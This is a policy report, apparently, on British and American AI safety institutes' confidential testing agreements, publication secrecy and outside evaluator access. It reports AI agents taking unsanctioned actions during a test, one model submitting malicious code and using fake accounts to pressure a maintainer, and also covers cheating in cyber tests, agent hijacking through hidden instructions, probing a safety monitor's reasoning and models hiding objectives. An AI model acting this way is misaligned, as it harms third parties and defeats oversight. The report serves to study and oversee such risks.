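| Advising | Comment on plans or proposals before someone else decides | AISI's advisory board, advisers on draft tests, grant reviewers |
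| Doing the research | Choose methods and often the exact question | Grants, joint projects, secondments, consortium task groups, Inspect Evals |
| Having a vote | Take part in a decision that others must follow | Funders of the Alignment Project, within its rules |

The roles lower in the table don't always bring more influence over the agenda. The security specialists in Las Vegas were only consulted, but AISI used their list to set priorities for joint projects. A secondee does research inside the institute but may spend the whole year on a question a manager chose. Grantees have more freedom because they propose their own projects, but AISI has already chosen the subject of the grant scheme.

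The funders vote only on which alignment projects get money, and most of the voters are governments, companies and charities that can afford to contribute. No arrangement described here gives academics or civil society groups a vote on what AISI or CAISI tests. Canada comes closer because two academics direct the CIFAR programme, but that programme covers only part of its research.

An institute has good reasons not to put its whole agenda to a vote. Outsiders without clearance couldn't see the intelligence behind a warning about biological weapons, and an AI company with a vote might try to steer tests away from its weaknesses. Neither problem would prevent a vote on a small part of the work. AISI could set aside money to test products already on sale and let a panel of nurses, welfare advisers and academics choose which ones. The panel wouldn't need secret information to choose, and AISI's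 staff could still design the tests.

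## Agreements with AI companies on confidential testing

The American and British institutes get unreleased models through written agreements with the companies that develop them. Most of the terms are secret, so outsiders know about the agreements mainly from official announcements, a few short memoranda and accounts of individual tests.

### The American agreements

CAISI signed its first two agreements in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, each company signed a memorandum of understanding that would give CAISI access to "major new models" before and after their release. CAISI and the companies would also study how to measure and reduce risks. CAISI planned to work closely with AISI when suggesting safety improvements to the two companies.

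A memorandum of understanding usually records what two parties intend to do, without creating legally enforceable duties. Jackson (2024), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*, described these two memoranda as not legally binding. Outsiders can't check this because NIST refused to release them. Its spokesperson cited "commercial sensitivities", according to Nextgov/FCW's *OpenAI, Anthropic to collab with NIST on AI safety testing* (2024). The public therefore doesn't know what counts as a major model, or how long before launch a company should provide it.

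On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced further agreements, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated the earlier ones to reflect the commerce secretary's instructions and President Trump's AI plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing With Google DeepMind*. NIST didn't list the changes, but its emphasis moved from safety risks, ways to reduce them and cooperation with Britain in the 2024 announcement to national security and international competition in the 2026 one, which didn't mention Britain. The British and American institutes still worked together, and published their joint assessment of Kimi K3 two months later.

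By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. If a company decides not to release one of those models, the public may never learn that it was tested. The Next Web noted that the agreements are voluntary and have no basis in statute.

The Commerce Department later deleted its own announcement of the May agreements. The Next Web's *The US Commerce Department deletes website details of Microsoft, Google, and xAI*, which relays a Reuters report, says visitors first saw an error message and then landed on CAISI's website. The department, the White House and the three companies gave no explanation. Some federal officials had publicly worried that early access to models would make the government a target for foreign spies, but there is no evidence that this concern led to the deletion. The deletion does not show that the agreements had ended, and it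 concealed very little because NIST had published an announcement on its own site and emailed it to subscribers.

### AISI's agreement with Google DeepMind

The British government has published general memoranda with Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as a minister's answer on Westminster Brief confirms. The Google DeepMind arrangement is the most useful public example because the company and AISI also announced a separate research agreement in December 2025.

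DSIT's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) runs for 36 months. It covers model access in half a sentence, which says Google DeepMind will give AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The two sides also intend to exchange information about what frontier models can do, including signs that AI progress is speeding up. The memorandum does not define "priority" or mention unreleased models, reduced safeguards or a minimum testing period. It is voluntary and not legally binding, so AISI would have no remedy under it if the company delivered a model late or not at all.

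The memorandum also covers products that Google might supply to the government. Google DeepMind and Google Cloud will explore a "Gemini for Government" offer for departments, and Google DeepMind will try to develop a version of Gemini based on England's national curriculum. Under the memorandum's terms, taking part won't help or harm the company when it bids for public contracts. But the department responsible for testing Google's models was also seeking Google's help with schools.

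The research agreement provides for shared data and joint publications, according to the AI Security Institute's *Deepening our partnership with Google DeepMind*. Its first subjects include AI's effect on the economy and how to monitor a model's written reasoning for signs that it isn't doing what people intended. For the economic research, experts will score simulated work tasks and sort them by features such as complexity, which could help predict changes in the job market. The company's announcement, *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025), adds a third subject, AI that harms people's wellbeing even while following their instructions correctly. University researchers could contribute to all three, but neither announcement mentions a role for them.

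AISI and Google DeepMind had been testing models together since November 2023, and both describe the research as an addition to that work. The public documents therefore reveal more about the research than about the tests, and none gives the terms on which Google DeepMind let AISI test Gemini 3 before its release.

In January 2026 a parliamentary question asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given AISI the same early access as Google DeepMind. Kanishka Narayan, the minister who replied, refused to give a "running commentary", citing commercial and security sensitivities, as Westminster Brief records. By July he was more open, telling MPs that AISI was receiving recent core models from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI before release, according to eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026). xAI wasn't on that list, although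 it had agreed to American testing two months earlier.

### What the companies hand over

Besides versions of a model with fewer safeguards, AISI wants regular discussions with the company's testers before and during a test. It asks them how to get the best performance from the model, what safeguards the company plans to add and what the company's internal tests found. The company's test results help AISI check its own. For example, if the company's staff get the model to solve 70% of a set of tasks and AISI gets only 40% on similar ones, AISI may be using the model badly.

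OpenAI gave AISI unusually deep access in 2025, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. AISI was testing the biological safeguards on GPT-5 and on ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on a computer. OpenAI supplied helpful-only versions, live signals from its filters and the written reasoning of its safety monitor, a separate system that looks for dangerous use. With that reasoning, a tester can work out why the monitor flagged a prompt and revise it, whereas an ordinary attacker sees only a refusal. AISI found more than a dozen weaknesses, and OpenAI made fixes in response.

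CAISI found two new flaws in ChatGPT Agent. Its testers combined ordinary software flaws with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. The attack worked about half the time. Under certain conditions, it let the testers control the agent's session remotely and impersonate the user. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Secrecy was useful here because publishing the attack before the fix would have put users at risk, and the fix was so quick that confidentiality needn't have delayed a paper for long.

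Companies frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. These versions are more dangerous to run. The July 2026 incident that led AISI to change its protocols happened during a cyber test in which AI agents had some safety filters off and access to the open internet. The agents took unsanctioned action in 10 of the 122 runs, according to AISI's *Incident Report*. eWEEK reports 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

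*Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026), by the AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that in the worst case Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press a maintainer into accepting it. The attempt failed, and AISI found no real-world harm. AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it, but the runs had started three days earlier. Before a university could run such a model, its agreement with the company would have to settle who monitors the agents and who pays for any damage.

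### Who may see a model, and for how long

The table sets out what is publicly known about the main terms.

| Term | United States | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| Models supplied | Models before and after release, often with safeguards reduced or removed | "Priority technical access" from Google DeepMind; helpful-only versions from OpenAI in some tests |
| Who may see them | CAISI staff and evaluators from across government | AISI staff on their group's named list who need the information |
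| Minimum testing time | Not public | Not public |
| Company review before publication | Not public | Not public |
| Whether academics or contractors may take part | Not public | Not public |

The American agreements allow testing in classified environments, and experts from several agencies give feedback through the TRAINS group. Both arrangements make it easier for defence and intelligence staff to take part, but they don't help academics without a security clearance. A professor on a temporary federal posting might count as a government evaluator for CAISI's unclassified tests, but that would depend on the wording of the agreements, which is secret.

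Lack of time could exclude outsiders even if the agreements allowed them to take part. AISI has considered doing most of its testing on a "proxy", an earlier model similar to the one the company plans to release. This could give testers extra weeks, which would help an academic who was waiting for paperwork. But if the company keeps training the model, tests on the proxy may miss new abilities. In 2024 AISI said that how similar the two models must be was still an open scientific question.

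A company's right to review a report might only let it remove trade secrets, or it might also let it object to conclusions. The public can't tell which kind of right the companies have, if they have one at all. When a company's staff co-author a joint paper, however, the company has a say in the text from the start.

### The dispute over British access in 2026

By the summer of 2026 there were signs that Britain's access to advanced models depended on the US government, which had temporarily blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. On 8 July Liam Byrne, chair of the Commons Business and Trade Committee, said that the US had delayed British access to some advanced models "in recent weeks" (transcript of *Artificial Intelligence, business and the future of the workforce*, 2026). Later that month, *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier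 AI* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the Trump administration was dictating which companies could use new models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

In September Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI first. Kelly (2026) reported in *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* that this was the first time Anthropic had left AISI out of pre-release tests of one of its models. Anthropic had limited the model to a group of American organisations, and said it was working with the US government to extend access to partners in the US and abroad.

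On 22 September Anthropic launched Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI launched GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Two days later Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies not to share their new models with AISI until American officials had tested them. The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan, 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*).

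The White House wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners. This is reasonable if a new model can find flaws in government software, because officials need time to fix them. But a senior official told Politico that the request was made "because they're American companies" and that the policy applied to every new frontier model. If so, AISI's earlier tests may have depended on the US finishing its own review in time.

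The news reports named only OpenAI and Anthropic, but the official's reason would apply equally to Google DeepMind. DeepMind is based in London, but Google LLC of Mountain View, California, signed the British memorandum. Britain's "priority technical access" might therefore rank behind the US government's access.

The White House reversed the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October cited in *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (The Straits Times, 2026). Representatives of Trump and the two companies didn't immediately comment. The next day, Narayan said that AISI would keep its access to models before release (Stan, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, 2026).

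AISI has published work on both companies' models since then. On 23 October it published its investigation of why Mythos 5 had misbehaved in July, but it already had that model before the dispute. Its tests of newer OpenAI models are better evidence that access has resumed. In December AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The models' safeguards were off, which suggests that OpenAI had given AISI more than the public versions, though not necessarily before either model launched.

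### Does secrecy buy access?

Supporters of strict confidentiality can argue that institutes would not get access to unreleased models without it. An unreleased model is among a company's most valuable secrets, and the company can refuse to share it. It will agree only if it trusts the institute, and each extra person with access makes a leak more likely. If each person had an independent 1% chance of leaking something, the chance of at least one leak would be just under 10% with 10 people and about 39% with 50. On this view, an institute that brings in a few academics for one test may lose the chance to test the next model, which would leave the public worse off.

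A British minister made part of this argument in the House of Lords, saying that developers respect AISI and "that is why it has early access", according to Westminster Brief. The access OpenAI gave in 2025 also fits the argument, since a company would be unlikely to let a tester it distrusted read its safety monitor's reasoning. Keeping the group small also protects the public from leaks of dangerous findings.

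But the 1% calculation assumes that everyone poses the same risk. An academic who marks a model's answers in a secure government office, without ever using the model, is less of a risk than one who runs it on a university computer. Companies also bring in outsiders when it suits them. Isaac and Larter name Apollo Research, Vaultis and Dreadnode among the outside groups that test Google DeepMind's models, including Gemini 3. These groups may have better security than a university department, but their involvement shows that a company can accept outsiders it has chosen itself. That does much less for independence than letting the institute choose them.

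The events of September, however, suggest that AISI could keep every secret and still lose access because another government asked the companies to wait. The official who explained the White House's request didn't accuse AISI of leaking anything. In *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) call AISI highly effective but warn that its way of working depends on the companies' goodwill. Two months before the request, researchers had told MPs that Britain couldn't rely on continued access to the most advanced systems (Oxford Martin School, *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access*, 2026).

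AISI has some bargaining power because companies have other reasons to cooperate. Its tests help them find faults before criminals do, and OpenAI and Anthropic have fixed dozens of problems that AISI helped identify, according to Westminster Brief. Companies can also point to government testing when politicians ask whether their products are safe. These benefits may explain why the July incident, which embarrassed both AISI and the companies, doesn't appear to have ended the relationship. AISI could use these benefits to bargain for a few places for academics.

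Under a voluntary agreement, the company being tested has the stronger position because it can decide which models to share, when to share them and how much technical help to give. Officials who worry about losing access to the next model might soften a finding or exclude a critic from testing without being asked, though there is no public evidence that a company has withheld a model to punish an institute for a critical report. Since the terms are secret, outsiders can't tell whether a company, the institute or a security rule kept an academic out of the testing.

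The case for secrecy is therefore much stronger for the models and dangerous findings than for the contracts. A rival learns nothing about how a model works from a clause that gives testers three weeks, or lets two named academics join them. DSIT has published its standard grant agreement, and UKRI its secondment contract, without revealing anyone's research. AISI and CAISI could do the same with a standard testing agreement, and keep the details of each model in a private annex. A paper on defence and security summarised by Smart Thinking similarly recommends common definitions for different levels of model access, and says that security concerns shouldn't obstruct outside tests that are critical to safety.

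Publishing the contracts would show who controls the terms but leave that control unchanged. The Ada Lovelace Institute wants a British regulator with the power to compel access and set conditions for release, according to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026). In a September letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), the chair of the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee asked Narayan whether voluntary commitments were still enough. Narayan had defended the voluntary system in July without ruling out a law. A law could stop a company from choosing which models to submit. But if the US government told the company to hold a model back, Britain might have to choose between waiting for it and doing without it.

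## Who decides what is published

Even when a company hands over a model on time, the public may never learn what the testers found. The testers may hold back a result that would help an attacker, the developer may object that it gives away a trade secret, or security officials may classify it. In the United States, according to press reports, the White House told CAISI in June 2026 to stop publishing its reviews of AI models.

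### How much CAISI was publishing

When NIST announced in May 2026 that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, it didn't say how many of them were public. NIST's list of CAISI's publications and earlier announcements suggest that there are about five public reports on named models. Two were the joint reports with AISI on American models in late 2024. The others covered Chinese models: several from DeepSeek, then Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI tested in November 2025, and DeepSeek V4 Pro, which it tested in April 2026. Five out of 40 is one in eight, but the true share may be a little higher because a single report can cover several models.

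CAISI had therefore stopped publishing full reports on American models well before the halt. The list shows none after 2024, although CAISI did describe the flaws it had found in ChatGPT Agent. By May 2026, its readers could learn more about Chinese models that anyone could download than about unreleased American models that only the government and a few chosen testers could examine.

### The June order and the halt

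President Trump signed an executive order on 2 June 2026 that gave the security agencies a larger part in testing. According to *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026), the order tells the Treasury secretary and the heads of the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cybersecurity agency to "develop and maintain a classified benchmarking process" to measure how well AI models can hack. These officials also set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks the developer for access to the model for up to 30 days before the developer releases it to its first trusted partners. The NSA director decides when it is appropriate to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

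In a classified process, someone has to give permission to release a result, whereas in unclassified work someone has to give a reason to withhold it. Academics without a clearance can't read the threshold, so if the agencies set it badly, the people who set it would be the best placed to notice. The order also makes the NSA director responsible for setting the standard and deciding which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists, a science policy nonprofit, criticised this arrangement because nobody outside validates the result.

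The government has good reasons to classify some of this. The NSA knows about software flaws and foreign hacking methods that it can't reveal, and a test built on that knowledge might expose it. But the government could publish a general description of the threshold, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human help, and keep the test tasks secret.

The week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported, citing unnamed sources, that officials had told CAISI to pause its public reports on model reviews while the government carried out the order. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* summarizes the Journal's story and names Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, as one of those officials. The reported motive was concern that models such as Anthropic's Mythos could help people carry out cyberattacks or make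 biological weapons. CAISI would keep testing models for the government.

Concern about danger may not have been the only motive. According to the Journal, some officials thought the order gave a new group a job that CAISI was already doing. A body that can't publish has less chance to show Congress what it is for. A White House spokeswoman said only that many agencies were contributing to the president's AI agenda.

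Budd, a Republican from North Carolina, wrote to Cairncross and the president's science adviser on 30 June. He supported the NSA's role but asked them to let CAISI publish "to the extent possible". He argued that published findings help other researchers build better tests, and that CAISI's work on DeepSeek's security flaws had helped American businesses avoid unsafe software.

In his 13 August letter complaining about Burns's removal, published by the House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, the Democrat Ro Khanna also asked the commerce secretary why the administration had blocked CAISI's reports. He complained too that CAISI had reportedly stopped including findings on censorship and Communist Party talking points in its evaluations of Chinese models, although Trump's own AI plan called for CAISI to publish them. CAISI's July summary on the Chinese model GLM-5.2 fits that complaint,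 since its key findings cover the model's abilities, safeguards and resistance to attack but not censorship. Both letters emphasise competition with China more than the safety of American models.

### Why a report on Kimi K3 still appeared

CAISI published the GLM-5.2 assessment on 17 July, more than a month after the reported instruction. It released the joint assessment of Kimi K3 with AISI six days later, and an assessment of another Chinese model, GLM-5.3, after that model's launch in August. CAISI has published nothing devoted to an American model since the halt, but it has continued to report on Chinese ones and to issue guidance on testing. The statement in the November AP story carried by ABC News that CAISI had "stopped publishing its research" is therefore too broad.

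Officials most likely applied the pause only to models that American companies submit, or at least made an exception for Chinese models. AISI's involvement can't fully explain why the Kimi K3 report was published, because CAISI published the GLM-5.2 report without AISI. Budd's letter may also have persuaded the White House to relax the instruction, but the government doesn't appear to have explained the exception.

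The Kimi K3 report is a good example of how much an institute can publish about hacking without helping hackers. In it, NIST gives the results of two tests. The first, ExploitBench, is a public set of 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser. Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. It never gained full control of the target program, while the best models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws. The second test used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours to attack. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5.

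The report also gives the number of attempts, so readers can judge how reliable the results are. Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack once in 10 tries. By a standard calculation, that is consistent with a true success rate anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. Simply calling Kimi K3 "much weaker" would have hidden this uncertainty. The two strongest models succeeded 6 and 7 times out of 10, which is far too small a difference to rank them.

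A university could repeat the ExploitBench part, because Carnegie Mellon University has made the test public and Moonshot AI planned to release the model's weights. It would struggle to check the comparison with American models, because the text doesn't name "the most cyber-capable U.S. models" and the testers had switched off safeguards that ordinary users can't disable. The claim that Kimi K3 is well behind therefore depends partly on results that outsiders can't verify.

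Publishing these results while withholding similar ones about American models is odd if the aim is to avoid helping attackers. An American company that finds its model is dangerous can tighten the safeguards or withdraw the model. Moonshot AI can't recall weights that people have already downloaded, and anyone who runs a copy can remove its safeguards. A warning that Kimi K3 can break into small, weakly defended networks is therefore more useful to a criminal than the same warning about a closed model. The government presumably decided that Kimi K3's score was safe to publish, so it is hard to see why a score for a released American model would not be. Protecting companies' secrets or reputations would explain the pattern better.

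### The August framework and the freedom of information lawsuit

The halt applied to results, but the government has also withheld the rules for the new testing process. An official said the framework was complete by 1 August, and on 4 August the White House went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and other companies but declined to publish it. According to an article on the AI Now Institute's website, only the participating companies would see the details. In Fortune (2026), Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology. Semafor reported in September that more than two dozen organisations from the left and right had asked the White House to release the framework.

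Protect Democracy, an American nonprofit, asked for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. Its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) shows that it asked the Commerce Department's export control bureau for the full text on 7 August. It also sent requests to the Treasury and two White House offices, and asked which companies were taking part and what legal authority the government was relying on. The law normally gives an agency 20 working days to respond and 10 calendar days to decide whether to speed up a request.

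The group sued on 1 September, according to Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), and asked a federal court to order the agencies to speed up. The Act doesn't cover the president's closest advisers, so the group also had to argue that the two White House offices count as agencies. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) points out that the cyber director's office had proposed its own freedom of information rules in March, which it would have had little need for if it believed it was outside the Act.

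The White House science office responded to the lawsuit within two weeks by sending 132 pages. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had blacked out almost everything except the names of two of the people involved in the discussion. The two sides reached an agreement later in September. But in November, the cyber director's office told the group that it would not produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

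An agency can lawfully withhold properly classified information, confidential business information from companies, and internal advice given before a decision. The protection for internal advice covers drafts and frank discussion, but it doesn't normally cover a policy the government has adopted and now applies. If officials are already using the framework to review models, they would have trouble withholding the final text as internal advice. They might do better to argue that the text is classified, or that parts of it reveal confidential information from companies.

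Protect Democracy asked for the rules, the participants and the legal basis, so winning the case wouldn't make the test results public. Someone who requested a report on an unreleased model would face the exemptions for classified and business information, and perhaps the separate protection for results produced under a CRADA.

In Britain, the Freedom of Information Act 2000 applies to DSIT and therefore to AISI. DSIT can refuse a request on grounds of national security or commercial harm, or because the request covers findings from ongoing research that it intends to publish, but it must first weigh the public interest in disclosure. This requirement doesn't apply to information that comes from the intelligence agencies. Anyone whose request is refused can complain to the Information Commissioner without paying for a lawyer.

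The British law also covers universities, which may make companies more nervous about sharing secrets with them. If a company emails an academic details of an unreleased model, a journalist could request the email. The university could use the exemptions too, but the company would be relying on a university information officer to apply them correctly.

### What AISI published in the same months

AISI continued to publish throughout the American halt. In July it released detailed results for two open models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro. It said it had chosen them as candidates for the strongest open model at hacking, and it described the short tasks and the longer attacks on simulated networks used to test them. That summer and autumn it also reported two embarrassments of its own, the cheating in its cyber tests and the exercise in which AI agents had acted against real targets.

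AISI published its most striking result on 1 December. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* reports that the two OpenAI models broke into AISI's hardest simulated company network. AISI had hardened this network and hadn't deliberately left a way in, unlike the one Kimi K3 attacked. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. AISI said the result supported OpenAI's decision to rate both models "Critical", the company's category for the most serious cyber risk.

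AISI also published the test's weaknesses. Nobody was defending the network, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error had given the models more access at the start than AISI intended. A reader can conclude that the models are extremely capable without assuming that a criminal could get the same result from the public version for $168. CAISI may well have made similar measurements and noticed similar errors, but the public can't know whether it did.

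AISI still leaves a lot out of what it publishes. A university can't repeat the December test without the simulated network, the settings and a version of the model with its safeguards off. AISI also publishes less about chemical and biological dangers than about hacking.

Missing reports are harder to interpret than published ones. Without press coverage such as Ruberry's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026), a visitor to AISI's website could not have told whether AISI had tested Anthropic's Mythos 5.1 and found nothing alarming, tested it and kept the findings secret, or never received it. Once models are on the market, AISI could list the ones it has tested and the date it received each one, without revealing any results. A company might dislike appearing late on the list or not at all, but that is not a matter of protecting trade secrets.

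### Companies and nonprofit evaluators

The public knows more about how AI companies negotiate with private evaluators, because some of the people involved have talked to reporters. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in September 2026 that outside evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" days later. But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) anonymously quotes two people who said both companies had been seeking significant control over publication.

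The companies were mainly worried about "embedded" evaluators, who work inside a company and could take what they learn to a rival. Proposed precautions included having company staff watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once. Having staff watch might discourage employees from telling evaluators things the company would prefer to keep quiet. Barring evaluators from working inside two companies at once seems reasonable, although it could cause a shortage of evaluators because the field is small.

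Stan (2026) reports the companies' replies in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*. Anthropic said its previous evaluators chose their own methods and decided what to publish. It said it keeps the right to review and approve reports by new firms while those firms learn how its models work. OpenAI said it didn't want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators may say when it has made large cuts. One of the two people said that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on from the stricter terms.

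These positions differ more than they may seem to. An evaluator can still publish an unwelcome conclusion if the company can only remove a paragraph about its training methods, but a company that can withhold approval can stop the conclusion or delay it until after a launch. Anthropic's rule for new firms is strictest when the evaluator has the least reputation to lose and probably most needs the next contract. In September, Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consultancy Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator, and it is paying for the work.

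Even an honest attempt to remove only trade secrets can weaken a report. Another person with experience of these dealings told Reuters that what companies consider crucial intellectual property can overlap with what evaluators need to judge risk. For example, Anthropic let METR see internal data for the *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November. METR estimated that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and attributed most of the speedup to AI helping with the research.

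Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up. The worry is plausible, since evidence about why research has become faster may show rivals what to copy. But because of the redactions, other scientists can't check the most important part of the estimate. METR disclosed the redactions and said publicly that Anthropic's own August risk report had understated the acceleration. An evaluator that Anthropic tightly controlled probably couldn't have published that criticism.

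Outside evaluators depend on company employees to answer their questions, and a dispute at OpenAI may make those employees more cautious. In October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust", saying its investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. The three dispute this and accuse the company of putting its own interests before safety, according to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Korbak said that talking to METR, an outside evaluator, was part of the job, and reported being told that the problem was how it was done.

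OpenAI says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". The researchers wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety. Outsiders can't settle this without knowing what information the three handled and what the company had authorised them to share. Both accounts could be partly right, because an employee can break a sensible confidentiality rule while telling an evaluator something the public ought to know. A written list of what staff may discuss with evaluators would protect the company's secrets and make it safer for employees to answer questions.

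None of these negotiations involved AISI or CAISI, but the same two companies supply models to both institutes and probably raise the same worries about trade secrets. The institutes may have better terms, because a government has more bargaining power than a small nonprofit, but those terms remain secret.

### Which details need to stay secret

The arguments for secrecy are strong for some parts of a report and weak for others. The table takes the main parts in turn.

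| Detail | Main reason to withhold it | When the reason weakens | What testers can usually still publish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working attack on a model or other software | Other people could use it | After a fix; perhaps never for an open model | The type of flaw, how serious it is and whether a fix exists |
| Steps towards a chemical or biological weapon | Other people could follow them | Rarely | The kind of test and the overall judgement |
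| Training methods and safeguard designs | Rivals could copy them | Slowly, as the methods become common | How well the model and its safeguards performed |
| Full set of test questions | Developers could train on them | When the testers retire the test | Sample questions, the number of tasks and the marking method |
| Scores, number of attempts and computing limits | They may reveal an unreleased model's abilities | At launch | All of them |
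| Company's rights to review and cut reports | Little | Already weak | The standard terms |

Scores are the most disputed item. A criminal could use a published score to choose a model, and a hostile government could use it to judge how far American companies have got. But once a model is on sale, criminals and governments can try it themselves, and banks and hospitals need the scores as a warning. The argument for withholding scores is stronger before launch, when a company can still add safeguards, and when testers find an ability that few people suspect, because the announcement itself would give attackers an idea.

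A company may also fear that an early result is wrong and will damage its reputation. That is a good reason to let the company see a draft and point out errors, which AISI allows by sharing its findings with the developer, but not to let the company decide whether the public sees the corrected version.

Trade secrets and dangerous findings also need different time limits. Software security researchers have long set deadlines for publishing the flaws they find. Google's Project Zero, for example, normally gives a company 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. An institute could adopt a similar limit for a flaw in a filter or a safety monitor, and extend it if the company showed that a fix would take longer. The same limit would make no sense for instructions that help someone make a nerve agent, because they would be just as dangerous after it expired.

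The case for publishing depends on what the reader wants to do. Members of parliament checking whether a company dealt with a serious finding need to know the result, when the company learned of it and what the company did next, but they don't need a working attack. A scientist looking for errors may need the transcripts, which are among the records institutes have most reason to withhold.

Replication also suffers when only one side's results are published. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares the Chinese model with named American ones. Scientists can and should test GLM-5.2 themselves and challenge the findings. An American company whose models CAISI examines only in private avoids that scrutiny, but it also loses the chance to have an independent body confirm that its safeguards work.

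Testers who have to withhold something can still disclose that they did. METR's readers, for example, know that the most informative evidence is missing and can trust the estimate a little less. The best notice would give the type of material removed, who asked for its removal and why, and whether the testers think the cut changes the reader's impression. An institute could include such a notice in every report without revealing the withheld material.

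## Letting outsiders examine a model without releasing its secrets

An outside researcher can study a model without having a copy of it. The company can keep the model on its own computers and let the researcher send it questions, or even look at its internal calculations, through an interface that controls what goes in and out. Researchers call this structured access. It could give academics much more access to unreleased models than a grant does, without requiring them to join an institute. How useful it is depends on how much the interface lets the researcher see and how much the company can see of the researcher's work.

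### Levels of access

*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access to an unreleased model into three levels. Black-box access lets a researcher send prompts and read the model's responses. Grey-box access adds a partial view of the internals and the ability to fine-tune the model. White-box access lets the researcher read and change all the internal signals. The table adds ordinary public use for comparison.

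| Level | What the researcher can do | Questions it can help answer | Main risk to the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public use | Use the released product with its safeguards on | What ordinary users encounter, such as wrong advice | Very little |
| Black-box | Query the model before release, sometimes in a helpful-only version or with filters off | Whether the model can do something dangerous when asked in known ways | Misuse of the version without safeguards |
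| Grey-box | Fine-tune the model and see the probability it gives each possible next word | How much ability ordinary prompting misses, and how reliable a score is | Clues to the model's size and design |
| White-box | Read and change internal signals, and train the model towards any chosen goal | Whether the model is hiding an ability or contains a planted trigger | Reconstruction of parts of the model |

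Even white-box access doesn't require the company to hand over the weights, because it can run the researcher's analysis on its own servers.

A little extra access, such as seeing next-word probabilities, can greatly reduce the number of questions researchers need to ask. Suppose a model picks the right answer to a multiple-choice question 70% of the time. A black-box researcher who asks the question 100 times will typically be off by about 5 percentage points, since the standard error is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100), or 0.046. A grey-box researcher can read the 70% directly after asking once. This helps a team with a small budget and a week to finish. But outsiders can also use these probabilities to work out details of a model's design, which is one reason companies are careful with them.

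Seth and Sankarapu (2026) point out in *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands* that a model hiding an objective during a test gives the same answers as a model that never had one, so more prompting can't distinguish them. They accept that ordinary tests are good enough to show that an ability exists or to measure bias, but they think researchers also need evidence from inside the model to show that a hidden objective is absent.

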